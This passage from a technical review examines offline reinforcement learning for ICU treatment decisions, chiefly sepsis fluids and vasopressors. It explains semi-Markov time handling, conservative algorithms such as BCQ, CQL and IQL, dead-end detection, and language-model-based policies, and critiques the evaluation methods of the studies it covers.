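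They estimated the value of each policy with weighted importance sampling (WIS). The effective sample size (ESS) is roughly the number of patients who contribute meaningfully to the estimate after reweighting. The results below are for the more stable of their two training methods, which estimates what clinicians would do in a given state from what they did in the most similar recorded states.

| Policy's step | Value on 1-hour data (95% interval) | ESS | Value on 4-hour data (95% interval) | ESS |
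|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5 to 97.9) | 48 | 94.9 (92.7 to 96.9) | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1 to 98.0) | 47 | 94.9 (92.7 to 96.8) | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0 to 99.4) | 26 | 94.9 (92.5 to 96.7) | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6 to 96.4) | 50 | 94.4 (92.0 to 96.3) | 144 |

Sun and Tang conclude that policies with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best and most consistently overall. Their results support this only weakly. On one-hour data, the four-hour policy had the highest value, though its effective sample size was below the minimum Sun and Tang had set. On four-hour data, the policies are almost indistinguishable, and FQE gave all four a value of 95.30. Sun and Tang read this as a sign that the policies behave similarly after the conversion between step lengths. The interval includes the clinicians' value in 15 of the 16 combinations of policy and data.

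The effective sample sizes are a reason for even more caution. In a group with 5.9 percent mortality, an estimate based on 48 patients depends on about three deaths. The effective samples were much larger with longer steps, reaching 341 with eight-hour steps, because the policy has fewer chances to differ from the clinicians. Longer steps can therefore make an evaluation look more reliable even though they describe the treatment less accurately.

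With the other training method, in which a neural network estimates the clinicians' habits, the effective sample size was instead always largest when the policy's step matched the data's. It fell below the minimum in 9 of the 16 combinations, and in one case it was about 2. Whether short steps help therefore depends on how the rest of the program works, as Sun and Tang say.

They also mention several limitations. They set the minimum effective sample sizes by hand, and many of the learned policies differed considerably from the clinicians' treatment. To have the same patients at every step length, they kept only records of at least eight hours, which excluded patients who died or left sooner. Hourly decisions may matter most for these patients.

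Apart from how finely their windows described the patient, the policies still differed in how heavily they discounted later outcomes, because Sun and Tang trained all of them with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. For a patient who survives to the end of an 80-hour record, this reduces the value of survival at the start to about 90 percent with eight-hour steps, but to about 45 percent with one-hour steps. Training with one-hour steps therefore favored reaching a good outcome early much more strongly. Matching the four-hour policy's discounting over the same number of hours would have required a factor of about 0.9975 per one-hour step.

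## Keeping the recorded time between decisions

Instead of cutting the record into windows, researchers can treat each recorded treatment change as a decision, use the measurements available at that moment as the state, and keep the time until the next decision. The man whose blood pressure fell to 55 mm Hg at 00:30 then correctly appears in the data as a patient with a pressure of 55 who got norepinephrine at 00:40. In the simulated diabetes trial by Frost and colleagues, policies trained on such data did much better than policies trained on binned data. The approach needs a model that allows steps of different lengths and, which is harder for sepsis, a rule for what counts as a decision.

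### Steps of different lengths

A *semi-Markov decision process* assigns a probability to each combination of next state and elapsed time, P(s′, Δt | s, a), rather than to each next state alone, as an ordinary Markov decision process does. A change of dose may lead to a new decision in twenty minutes or in five hours, and the model treats that wait as part of what happens to the patient.

Training moves Q(s, a) towards this target:

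ρ + γ^Δt × max Q(s′, a′)

Here Δt is the time until the next decision, γ is the discount factor per unit of time, and ρ is the discounted sum of all rewards received before that decision. Unlike in the usual target, γ is raised to the power Δt.

Suppose γ is 0.99 per hour, a doctor raises the hypothetical woman's norepinephrine, and her state at the next decision has a value of 60. If that decision comes after half an hour, the factor is 0.99^0.5, or about 0.995, and the state contributes 59.7 to the target. If it comes after six hours, the factor is 0.99⁶, or about 0.941, and the state contributes 56.5. An ordinary algorithm with a discount of 0.99 per step would use 59.4 in both cases.

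Rewards during the gap can matter more. If each hour with the patient's blood pressure in range earns one point, she can collect 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁵, or 5.85 points, in six hours, but only about half a point in half an hour. If each decision earned one point instead, the program would favour treatments after which doctors came back often.

For sepsis, the main benefit of keeping the recorded times is probably that the data would show the blood pressure the doctor was responding to and what followed, which binned data often don't. The corrected discount is probably less important, because elapsed time drops out of the target when the only reward is for survival and γ equals 1.

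### A general recipe

The theory is decades old, but it mostly dealt with programs that learn by trial and error. In *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the first general method for applying it to a fixed set of records. They treat "keep to this prescription until the next visit" as an *option*, a course of action that lasts for several basic time steps. Each row of data contains the starting state, the option, the discounted reward collected along the way, the ending state and the number of steps, k. Almost any algorithm that learns Q-values can use these rows if γ^k replaces γ and the collected reward replaces the immediate one.

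Fatemi and colleagues made semi-Markov versions of the deep Q-network (SDQN), the double deep Q-network (SDDQN) and batch-constrained Q-learning (SBCQ), which avoids actions that clinicians rarely took. They first tested them on a small grid, where a program earned 10 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 for crossing the third row anywhere except at the right-hand edge. Each choice committed the program to one, two or four steps, depending on where it was. The ordinary algorithms counted every choice as one step, so they got the route lengths wrong and took an apparent shortcut that incurred the penalty. All three semi-Markov versions found the best route. When the three were trained on fixed datasets, SBCQ did much better than the other two on small datasets, and the others at best matched it on large ones.

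The medical test case was dosing warfarin, a blood thinner that clinicians adjust to keep a measure of clotting called the INR between 2 and 3. The data covered 28,444 patients from four trials, whose visits were one day to three months apart, with an average of 23 days. The program could keep the weekly dose or change it by one of six amounts, and it earned a point for each day with the INR in range. Clinics measured the INR only at visits, so Fatemi and colleagues drew a straight line between readings to estimate the daily rewards. This is safer than filling in a missing lactate the same way, because the estimates affected only the reward, not the state.

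For comparison, they trained the ordinary batch-constrained algorithm on the same records cut into daily steps. Its policy mostly kept the dose the same. At the average interval, even a clinician who changed the dose at every visit would produce 22 daily rows of "keep the dose" for each change. SBCQ instead changed doses in roughly the same directions as clinicians, slightly favoring increases. This shows it learned more from the records, but not that patients would do better on its advice. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the daily version, whose states contained interpolated INR values and therefore information from the next visit.

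Fatemi and colleagues also tried the simpler solution of keeping the ordinary model and adding time to the state. Training hardly converged, which they attribute to the limited data becoming too sparse once patients also differed by time.

### Insulin4RL and the decision to change nothing

A log of treatment changes has no entry for a decision to change nothing. If a doctor sees a woman's blood pressure of 67 at 02:40 and leaves her norepinephrine dose unchanged, the log contains the reading but no action. A program that learned only from changes would have no examples of waiting and could never recommend it.

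Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, solve this for insulin infusions in intensive care by counting every blood glucose reading as a decision, since that is when a clinician would be most likely to ask a program for advice. They look at the infusion rate from 5 minutes before the reading until 30 minutes after it or 5 minutes before the next reading, whichever comes first. Starting 5 minutes early presumably allows for small errors in the charted times. They label the action "maintain" if the rate changes by less than 0.25 units per hour, "change" if it changes by more, and "stop" if it falls from above 0.1 to below 0.1 units per hour.

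The dataset contains 376,310 decisions for 12,209 patients in MIMIC-IV. Each state lists up to 400 events from the previous week, with the value of each event and how long ago it occurred, so there is no need to average measurements or fill in missing values.

A network trained to imitate the clinicians was good at predicting when they would stop the infusion, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was worst at predicting when they would leave the rate unchanged, scoring 0.82. Frost and Harris suggest that clinicians may differ more about when to do nothing than about when to act.

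They then trained two offline algorithms, each once with a discount of 0.95 per decision and once with a discount of 0.999 per minute. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimated a higher value for all four policies than for the clinicians' care, and the highest for a semi-Markov one. This result is weaker evidence for semi-Markov learning than the simulated trial. A discount of 0.999 per minute reaches 0.95 after 51 minutes, but decisions in the dataset were about 90 minutes apart on average, so the two kinds of policy also differed in how heavily they discounted the future overall. The reward also depends only on the next glucose reading, so a well-controlled patient whom nurses check every hour accumulates about twice as much reward as one whom they check every two hours.

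### Why sepsis is harder

With insulin, one measurement prompts changes to one drug, but sepsis involves at least two treatments, which clinicians adjust at different times. They started the woman's bolus at 23:00 and raised her norepinephrine at 00:20. If a change to either counts as a decision, the interval that began with the bolus ends at 00:20, when the fluid may still be affecting her. The state at 00:20 must then include the recent fluid, or the program will attribute the fluid's later effects to the norepinephrine. The action must also describe the whole treatment, such as "start 500 mL and keep norepinephrine at 0.05".

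Fluids are given as both boluses and continuous infusions. Insulin4RL records a dose as a bolus if it takes a minute or less and as a rate otherwise, and it merges overlapping infusions of the same drug. By that rule, the woman's half-litre is an infusion at 1,000 mL per hour from 23:00 to 23:30. It ended because the bag was empty, not because anyone decided to stop it. If the program treated the end of every bag as a decision, it would learn that doctors keep choosing to stop fluids.

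Errors in charted times matter more when the recorded times are kept than when the data are binned. Suppose a nurse charts the start of the man's norepinephrine at 00:25 instead of 00:40. His pressure of 55 was recorded at 00:30, so the drug seems to come before the fall in pressure, which is the same reversal that binning causes. In a four-hour window, a 15-minute error would usually make no difference. The quality of the times also varies within MIMIC-III. Lu and colleagues mention that a newer system recorded treatments in more detail from 2008 onwards.

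The decision to wait is probably the biggest obstacle, because sepsis has no measurement that marks each decision the way a glucose reading does. Monitors measure blood pressure constantly, and if every reading counted as a decision, nearly all the actions would be "wait", as in the daily warfarin data. If only lactate results counted, the program would miss most changes to norepinephrine.

### Decision points in low blood pressure

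Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment*, choose decision points by how much clinicians disagreed. They argue that records can support a recommendation only where clinicians treated similar patients differently, because otherwise there is no alternative treatment to compare.

The study used 15,653 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III in which the patient had low blood pressure, and four actions: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both. The method first learns which measurements best predict the clinicians' choice and uses them to measure how similar two states are. An action is valid in a state if clinicians chose it in at least 20 very similar states, and a state with more than one valid action is a *decision point*. The method then groups the decision points into 33 clusters and removes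 everything else from each patient's record. If a patient stays in one cluster for several hours, those hours become a single decision.

Doing nothing therefore counts as an action only where some clinicians treated similar patients, which avoids many trivial decisions to wait. Thirty-three clusters are also few enough for doctors to inspect one by one, unlike the AI Clinician's 750. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) gave three learned policies values of −0.93 or −0.94, compared with −1.11 for the clinicians. The effective sample sizes were around 1,900 out of 3,914 test stays, whereas the one-hour policies that Sun and Tang tested on hourly data had about 50. Fewer decisions probably explain part of the difference, but Zhang and colleagues also capped the largest weights, which by itself raises the effective sample size.

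The method doesn't keep the recorded times, however. Zhang and colleagues started from hourly bins, so their data already had the problems of binning. They then discounted each step by 0.98, whether the patient took an hour or a day to move to the next cluster. The semi-Markov target would correct the discount, but finding decision points in the original log would take more work.

### When to ask the policy for advice

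A policy trained on natural decision times is based on what happened when clinicians returned at their usual times. Suppose that doctors in the records who gave a 500 mL bolus typically reconsidered after two hours. If a hospital runs the policy on monitor data every 15 minutes and the patient's blood pressure stays low, the policy might recommend a bolus each time, for a total of 4 litres in two hours. Including recent fluids in the state reduces this risk, but the records contain few decisions made 15 minutes after a bolus, and most of those were probably about patients who were getting worse.

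Asking the program for advice too rarely is also dangerous. In the records, a large increase in norepinephrine may have good results because a nurse checked the blood pressure ten minutes later and lowered the dose. If the next request for advice comes four hours later, the patient stays on the high dose until then. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* points out that most such programs apply safety limits only at each decision, although a patient can be harmed between decisions.

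The simplest precaution is to use the same events, such as a new lactate result, a blood pressure below 65 or a nurse's request, to mark decision points both in training and at the bedside. The rule could also set a maximum gap, after which someone has to review the patient anyway. Even then, a hospital whose staff check patients more or less often than those in Boston would have different gaps, and the policy's values might not hold there.

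### Sepsis policies trained with recorded times

None of the sepsis studies in Frost and colleagues' review modelled the time between decisions. But the review doesn't include *Time-Aware Q-Networks* (2021), in which Kim and Chi had already trained a sepsis policy on irregularly timed records.

The study used 4,410 hospital visits from the Mayo Clinic, half of which involved septic shock. The time between events ranged from 1 minute to 97.9 hours, with an average of 27 minutes. Each event was a step at which the program chose among no treatment, oxygen, an anti-infective drug and a vasopressor. It could not choose fluids or any dose. The program lost up to 50 points as the patient got worse and regained them when the patient recovered. The discount was 0.1^(Δt/48), with Δt in hours, so a reward two days away counted for 10 percent of its full value. With a discount of 0.99 per hour, it would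 have counted for 62 percent.

Kim and Chi compared policies by the rate of septic shock among test visits in which at least 90 percent of the treatment matched the policy's advice. The rate was 3.4 percent for their best time-aware network and 27.4 percent for an otherwise equivalent network that was not time-aware. But over ten training runs, an average of about 108 visits per run matched the first policy and about 12 matched the second, so each rate reflects only three or four cases of shock. Among simpler networks, adding time lowered the rate from 10.2 to 8.7 percent in one design and raised it from 8.9 to 11.8 percent in another. Patients who needed little treatment may also have matched a policy that often advised none.

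A more basic problem is that the state included the recorded time until the *next* observation. A short gap can reveal a decline that hasn't happened yet, because clinicians come back early when a patient suddenly gets worse, even if they often plan the next check in advance, as Kim and Chi reason. The semi-Markov model avoids this by treating the gap as part of the outcome.

No published policy for fluid and vasopressor doses seems to have been trained on the recorded decision times of real sepsis patients. The closest work uses simulated patients. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate continuous-time simulator to each of 770 patients' records from MIMIC-III. Its policies choose both a treatment and how long to continue it before the next decision.

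On simulators of 70 patients not used to train the shared policies, choosing the timing lowered a shared policy's average SOFA score from 7.96 to 7.45 but hardly changed the score at 96 hours (7.28 compared with 7.34). For policies trained on each patient's own simulator, the score at 96 hours rose from 5.63 to 5.87, and patients spent slightly less time with lactate below 4 mmol/L. These differences are small compared with the variation between patients (a standard deviation of nearly 2 points), and Wang and colleagues trained each policy only once. These policies learned by trial and error in the simulators. When Wang and colleagues trained policies on fixed datasets, they used only fixed intervals.

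## Learning a policy without trying treatments

An algorithm can learn a policy from the records by estimating the value of every treatment in every state and recommending the treatment with the highest value. With a fixed set of records, the highest estimate often belongs to a treatment that clinicians rarely gave, which makes the recommendation unreliable. The main algorithms in the field differ mostly in how they deal with this problem.

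### Why rare treatments look best

Suppose 90 percent of patients survive on either of two treatments. Clinicians gave the common treatment to a thousand similar patients, of whom about 900 survived, and the rare one to only three. The chance that all three survived is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. If they did, the rare treatment has an observed survival rate of 100 percent, and the algorithm chooses it over the common one based on only three patients.

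A rarely used treatment can appear better than a common one by chance, even if it is worse. If its true survival rate is 70 percent, the chance that three out of three patients survive is 34 percent. With five such treatments, each given to three patients, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 88 percent. The usual sepsis grid has 25 treatments, and in most patient states clinicians use only a few of them often.

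A neural network returns a value even for a treatment that no clinician ever gave in a particular state, and that value may be far too high. A program learning a game would try the overrated move, lose, and lower its estimate. Wanjari explains in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) that an offline learner can't try the treatment, so the error stays and spreads through the Bellman equation. If a treatment has an inflated value in a patient's state at 04:00, every treatment at midnight that leads to that state looks better too.

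Suppose the hypothetical woman with septic shock resembled 200 earlier patients, who survived at the rates below. The value counts survival as +1 and death as −1, and ignores later decisions.

| Treatment | Share of patients | Survived | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolus only | 60% | 84 of 120 | 0.40 |
| More norepinephrine only | 35% | 52 of 70 | 0.49 |
| Both | 5% | 9 of 10 | 0.80 |

Giving both treatments looks much better than giving either alone, but the difference could be due to chance. If the true survival rate with both were 70 percent, the same as for the bolus, there would still be a 15 percent chance of at least nine out of ten patients surviving.

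### Behaviour cloning and deep Q-learning

*Behaviour cloning* avoids the problem by ignoring outcomes. It trains a network to predict what clinicians did, by minimising −log π(a | s) over the recorded treatments. For the woman, the network would give probabilities of about 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. This method copies clinicians' mistakes along with their skill, and it can't identify a better treatment. It is still a useful baseline, because if an algorithm that uses outcomes does no better, using them hasn't helped.

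Deep Q-learning uses the outcomes but has no protection against overestimation. For each recorded step, training moves the Q-value towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × max Q′(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here η is a small learning rate, and Q′ is an older copy of the network, which keeps the target from shifting at every update. Suppose the earlier treatment that led to the woman's present state has a value of 0.30. With no immediate reward, a discount of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, the target is 0.99 × 0.80, or about 0.79, and the value rises to 0.35. The 0.80 comes from the ten patients who got both treatments.

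The double and duelling versions, which Raghu and colleagues used for sepsis, change this calculation slightly. The target in the double version is

r + γ × Q′(s′, the a′ with the highest Q(s′, a′))

The duelling version splits each Q-value into a state value V and a treatment advantage A:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − average of A(s, ·)

Using two networks reduces overestimation, but it can't correct a lucky run in the records, because both networks learn from the same ten patients.

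A policy learned from records can disagree with doctors almost all the time. In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) trained a double deep Q-network on records of 1.3 million clinic visits for type 2 diabetes. It chose the same treatment as the doctor at only 1.5 percent of visits. When a patient's long-term blood sugar was above target, it recommended more treatment 97.5 percent of the time, while doctors gave more 40.3 percent of the time. Doctors do sometimes fail to increase treatment when they should, but when a policy almost never agrees with them, the records contain very little evidence to support it.

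### Masking rare treatments

*Batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ) removes rare treatments from the list before it looks for the best one. In the usual version for a fixed list of treatments, a network first estimates the behaviour policy, π_b. A treatment stays on the list only if

π_b(a | s) / (highest π_b in that state) > threshold

The target is the same as in deep Q-learning, except that the maximum covers only the treatments that remain. With a threshold of 0.3, norepinephrine stays on the woman's list because its ratio is 0.35 / 0.60 = 0.58, while the combination is removed because its ratio is 0.08. The policy then recommends norepinephrine.

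BCQ will never recommend the combination, even if it is better. The AI Clinician had a similar limit, since it discarded transitions with fewer than five examples. BCQ's threshold is instead a share of clinicians' choices, so it would exclude a treatment that 5 percent of clinicians chose even if 10,000 patients had received it, but keep one given to two of the only four patients in a rare state. The mask also depends on a good estimate of the behaviour policy, which is hard to get for unusual patients.

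### Penalising unrecorded treatments

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) keeps every treatment on the list but lowers the values of those with little data. It adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

½ × [Q(s, a) − target]² + α × [log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The sum runs over all treatments, so the penalty pushes down whichever ones have high values. The last term pushes the recorded treatment back up. If the target stays fixed and the network can fit any value, the result is

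Q(s, a) = target − α × [p(a) / π_b(a | s) − 1]

where p(a) is exp Q(s, a) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all treatments. A treatment with a high value and a low share in the records therefore loses the most. The strength of the penalty, α, decides what the woman gets.

| α | Bolus | Norepinephrine | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

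At 0.01 the policy still gives both treatments, and at 0.1 it chooses norepinephrine alone. Nobody can tell from the records which setting is right, because that depends on whether the nine survivors were lucky. The adjusted values are also no longer estimates of survival. The combination's value of 0.30 would correspond to 65 percent survival, but 90 percent of the patients who received it lived.

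In the diabetes study, CQL agreed with doctors at 62.5 percent of visits, far more often than the double network. But Nambiar and colleagues worried that CQL could be too cautious. When clinicians mostly choose one treatment, CQL tends to recommend that treatment even where it is a poor choice. In their sepsis data, from 18,923 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III, the most common action was the lowest dose of both fluid and vasopressor, accounting for 27.1 percent of windows.

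They resampled the training data so that rare treatments appeared more often, while leaving what followed each treatment unchanged. This weakened the penalty on rare treatments and raised the policy's score, estimated with weighted importance sampling (WIS), from 0.175 to 0.210. Reducing α to 0.1 gave 0.203. Over three training runs, the scores had standard deviations between 0.018 and 0.075, so the differences may be due to chance. Resampling also repeats the same few patients without adding any evidence about the treatment. The scale of the scores is doubtful too. Survival counted as +1 and death as −1, so the clinicians' score of 0.095 would mean that only about 55 percent of their patients survived, far below the true figure for sepsis in this database.

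### Never asking about unrecorded treatments

*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) never uses the value of a treatment that isn't in the records. It replaces the maximum in the target with a separate estimate of the state's value, V(s′):

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × V(s′) − Q(s, a)]

To get V, the algorithm looks only at the treatments clinicians actually gave in each state, and fits V to the upper part of their Q-values. It does this with a lopsided squared error:

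|τ − 1[Q(s, a) < V(s)]| × [Q(s, a) − V(s)]²

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if not. With τ at 0.5, V is the ordinary average of Q. With τ at 0.8, an error counts four times as much when Q is above V as when it is below, which pulls V upwards. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded treatment.

For the woman's state, the average over the 200 patients is 0.45 and the maximum is 0.80. With τ at 0.8, V is 0.50. The ten patients who got both treatments raise V a little but don't determine it alone. If they did well by luck, that luck therefore inflates the values of earlier decisions much less than it would if V were the maximum.

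This still leaves the choice of treatment. IQL usually makes it with *advantage-weighted regression*, which is behaviour cloning in which better treatments count for more. Each recorded treatment gets a weight of

exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)] / β)

The setting β controls how strongly the policy favours high values. With β at 1, the policy chooses both for the woman 7 percent of the time, slightly more often than clinicians did. With β at 0.1, it chooses both 66 percent of the time. IQL therefore keeps treatments nobody gave from affecting the values, but the policy can still favour a treatment that ten patients received.

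*Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of learning to a choice among no treatment, fluids, vasopressors and both. It fits V directly to what followed each recorded step, without averaging over patients who got the same treatment. Because the error is lopsided, good luck then raises V as well as good treatment does, for example when a patient would have recovered anyway. The final system also relies heavily on imitation, because either of two classifiers trained on the recorded treatments overrides the learned policy when it is confident enough that a patient should get fluids or vasopressors.

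Wanjari reports the opposite problem, that ordinary IQL "collapses to behaviour cloning" on MIMIC-III sepsis data. The learned policy agreed with clinicians 68.7 percent of the time, and its choices had slightly lower Q-values than theirs. Wanjari's version reduces the reward for each recorded step by a penalty based on how far that step is from the ten most similar steps. Agreement fell to 64.2 percent, and the policy's choices had slightly higher Q-values than the clinicians'. But those Q-values come from the network that learned the policy, so they can't show that its choices are better for patients.

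### When the same data give different policies

An algorithm that avoids rare treatments can still learn different policies depending on design choices. Lu and colleagues trained a duelling double deep Q-network for sepsis many times, changing one reasonable design choice at a time. Leaving past treatments out of the state, using four-hour steps and rewarding long-term outcomes each changed the recommended doses, often by a large amount.

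The recommendations also depended on the network's random starting weights. Lu and colleagues trained their basic model five times, changing only these weights. The fluid recommendations were similar, but the vasopressor recommendations varied a lot. The policies had similar estimated values, so those values could not be used to identify the best one. Researchers who train several networks and publish the one with the highest estimated value are therefore choosing among treatments largely by chance.

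Switching between two common types of recurrent network had a similar effect. Both recommended vasopressors much more often than clinicians gave them, but one also recommended fluids much more often. When Lu and colleagues removed past treatments from the state as well, that network recommended the maximum dose of both fluids and vasopressors most of the time.

Some of the policies' recommendations were clearly wrong whichever network Lu and colleagues used. In patients with SOFA scores below 5, the policies recommended vasopressors five to seven times as often as physicians gave them. In the sickest patients, physicians commonly gave the highest doses of both treatments, but the policies rarely recommended them. Lu and colleagues think the networks were extrapolating to treatments that clinicians seldom gave to such patients. Confounding by severity of illness could produce the same pattern.

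Lu and colleagues tested only a network with no safeguard against recommending rare treatments. Recommendations from a method such as BCQ or CQL might vary less, but they would probably still vary, because several common treatments can also have nearly equal values. Lu and colleagues suggest looking for recommendations that stay the same across many settings, then having doctors and epidemiologists examine them. This would give advice for fewer patients, but the advice would depend less on the program's settings.

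### Offering several treatments

If several treatments are about equally good, the program can show all of them and let the doctor choose. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) developed *set-valued policies* for this in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. Two doses may give the same chance of survival, but one may have worse side effects, and the patient may have a preference that the reward doesn't include.

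A rule that lists every treatment whose value is within, say, 5 percent of the best can lose much more than 5 percent overall. Each value assumes the best possible care afterwards, but the doctor may pick the worst treatment on the list every time. If the only reward comes at the end, a 5 percent loss at each of 18 decisions could leave about 40 percent of the original value.

Tang and colleagues therefore value each treatment on the assumption that every later choice is the worst one on the list. A treatment qualifies if this value is at least (1 − ζ) times the best possible value of the state, where ζ is the loss the designers will accept. The update is

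Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × min Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

with the minimum over the treatments on the next state's list. If the list is empty, the algorithm uses the ordinary maximum. Tang and colleagues prove that this works when rewards are never negative and a patient can never return to an earlier state. They also applied it to the AI Clinician's data, with its 750 clusters, where patients can return to a cluster they have left, so the guarantee doesn't cover that use.

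Errors in the values can distort the list, because an overrated rare treatment can push well-tested ones off it. With survival rates as the values and ζ at 10 percent, the woman's cutoff is 81 percent because the combination's survival rate is 90 percent, and only the combination makes the list. If a mask removes the combination first, the cutoff falls to 67 percent, and the doctor can choose between the bolus and norepinephrine.

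*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) sorts doses into accepted, rejected and unobserved, so a doctor can see whether a dose is not recommended because patients did badly on it or because there are no data. The study also found that putting dissimilar patients in the same state biased the policy towards doing nothing.

### Flagging treatments that may lead to death

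Ruling out a bad treatment can be easier than finding the best one, which requires knowing how every treatment turns out. To rule one out, it may be enough to know that similar patients who received it nearly always died. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* uses reinforcement learning to identify treatments to avoid. It defines a *dead-end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever anyone does, though death may be many hours away.

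The method trains two networks on the same records, with no discounting. One gets a reward of −1 when a patient dies and zero otherwise. Its value is Q_D(s, a), and −Q_D(s, a) is the probability of death after treatment a in state s, assuming the best possible care from then on. The other network gets +1 when a patient survives, and its value Q_R(s, a) estimates the chance that the patient can still be saved. The program raises a flag if Q_D and Q_R are both below set thresholds. It uses two networks because either may be wrong when data are limited.

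The method also limits how often a policy may choose a treatment:

π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

If a treatment leads to death at least 80 percent of the time, Q_D is −0.8 or lower, and the policy may choose it at most 20 percent of the time. This rule becomes impossible to follow close to a dead-end. If each of the 25 treatments carries a 97 percent risk, the policy may choose each one at most 3 percent of the time, which adds up to only 75 percent. The choices must total 100 percent, so the program has to issue a warning instead of a recommendation.

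In MIMIC-III sepsis records, the study found that 12 percent of the treatments given to patients who later died had reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. The networks also detected serious deterioration four to eight hours before clinicians intervened. If the warnings are right, clinicians could use some of that time to change the treatment.

However, old records can show only that patients who looked similar died under the care they got, not that a patient was beyond saving. A treatment that doctors reserve for the dying will look dangerous even if it is harmless. The networks also still take a maximum over treatments, which can overestimate values. Overestimated values make patients look safer than they are, so the program raises fewer false alarms but misses some real dangers.

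A follow-up, *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), estimates the full range of possible outcomes, not just the average. Designers can then choose how much weight to give the worst outcomes, and the method warns earlier than the original. More cautious settings are also likely to raise more false alarms.

Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, show the doctor such a range for each of nine treatments. The range can matter because, with a reward of +15 for survival and −15 for death, an average near zero may describe a patient who is about equally likely to live or die. Nanayakkara and colleagues also train several networks on different samples of patients and measure uncertainty by how much the networks disagree. This uncertainty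 was highest when patients began to deteriorate, which is when a doctor would most want advice.

Nanayakkara and colleagues' policy consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, whereas clinicians had given them only about 40 percent of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. The result held when they changed the algorithm or required most of the networks to agree. But they point out that families often decide with doctors to stop life-prolonging treatment, and the training data didn't include these decisions. Networks trained without this information would all make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't rule it out.

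### Transformers and language models

A *Decision Transformer* learns to predict what the clinician did next, rather than searching for the highest value. Its inputs are the patient's states and past treatments, in sequence, and a number for how well things turned out. At the bedside, someone enters a good outcome as the target, and the model predicts what clinicians did for patients who had such an outcome.

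Of the 200 patients like the woman, 145 survived. A model asked for survival copies the treatment of those survivors, of whom 58 percent got a bolus, 36 percent norepinephrine and 6 percent both. The result is almost the same as behaviour cloning. The model is unlikely to favour a rare treatment, but it also learns little from the outcomes when most patients survive on every treatment.

*ClinSDT* adds a small language model to this design. Fixed rules turn the measurements into three short descriptions, of the patient's overall condition, the response to the last treatment and the current risks. The language model only converts these descriptions into numbers for the transformer and doesn't recommend treatment. A separate network predicts how the patient would respond to doses within two levels of the clinician's on each drug. If it predicts a better severity score for one of these doses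 with enough confidence, the policy learns to choose that dose.

Over ten simulated steps in MIMIC-III, ClinSDT had a predicted improvement of 8.75 points on the severity score, compared with 2.94 for the best alternative. But each method's improvement was predicted by its own network, so a method could rank higher because its network tended to predict larger improvements. The tests of the descriptions are also hard to interpret. Removing any one of them cut the result to between 0.84 and 1.37, yet removing all three left it at 1.53. If each description held useful information, removing all three should have lowered the result the most.

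Other 2026 systems give language models different supporting roles. Xu and colleagues use one to design the reward in *medR*, MORE-CLEAR uses one to add clinical notes to the patient's state, and Kumar and colleagues use one to write a justification for the chosen treatment. In all three systems, a numerical model still learns the policy.

### A language model proposes and a critic chooses

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) let a language model propose the doses. Their system, R-LLMC, combines behaviour cloning and IQL in separate models. They trained it on 4,043 patients from MIMIC-III, tuned it on another 450 and tested it on 500. It uses four-hour steps and the usual 25 treatments.

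The language model, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, reads the patient's current measurements as labelled text, such as a heart rate of 74 marked as normal. Pei and colleagues trained it to answer with only two digits from 0 to 4, one for the vasopressor level and one for the fluid level. The program reads off the probability the model gives each digit, which yields an exact probability for all 25 treatments:

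p(vasopressor, fluid) = p(vasopressor) × p(fluid | vasopressor)

A language model that answered in free text would not give these probabilities, which researchers need in order to use the standard methods for estimating the policy's value from old records.

The critic consists of three networks trained much as in IQL, with τ at 0.8. Each network has two outputs for every treatment. The critic averages each output over the three networks and uses the lower average as the treatment's value. A large gap between the two averages suggests that the data contain little information about that treatment.

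At each step, the program draws eight proposals from the language model, with repeats allowed. It discards those with a large gap, unless that would discard all of them, and recommends the remaining proposal with the highest value. The outcomes of past patients influence only this choice, not the training of the language model.

The program recommends a treatment with probability F⁸ − (F⁻)⁸. Here F is the total probability the language model gives to that treatment and all those the critic ranks below it, and F⁻ is the same total without that treatment.

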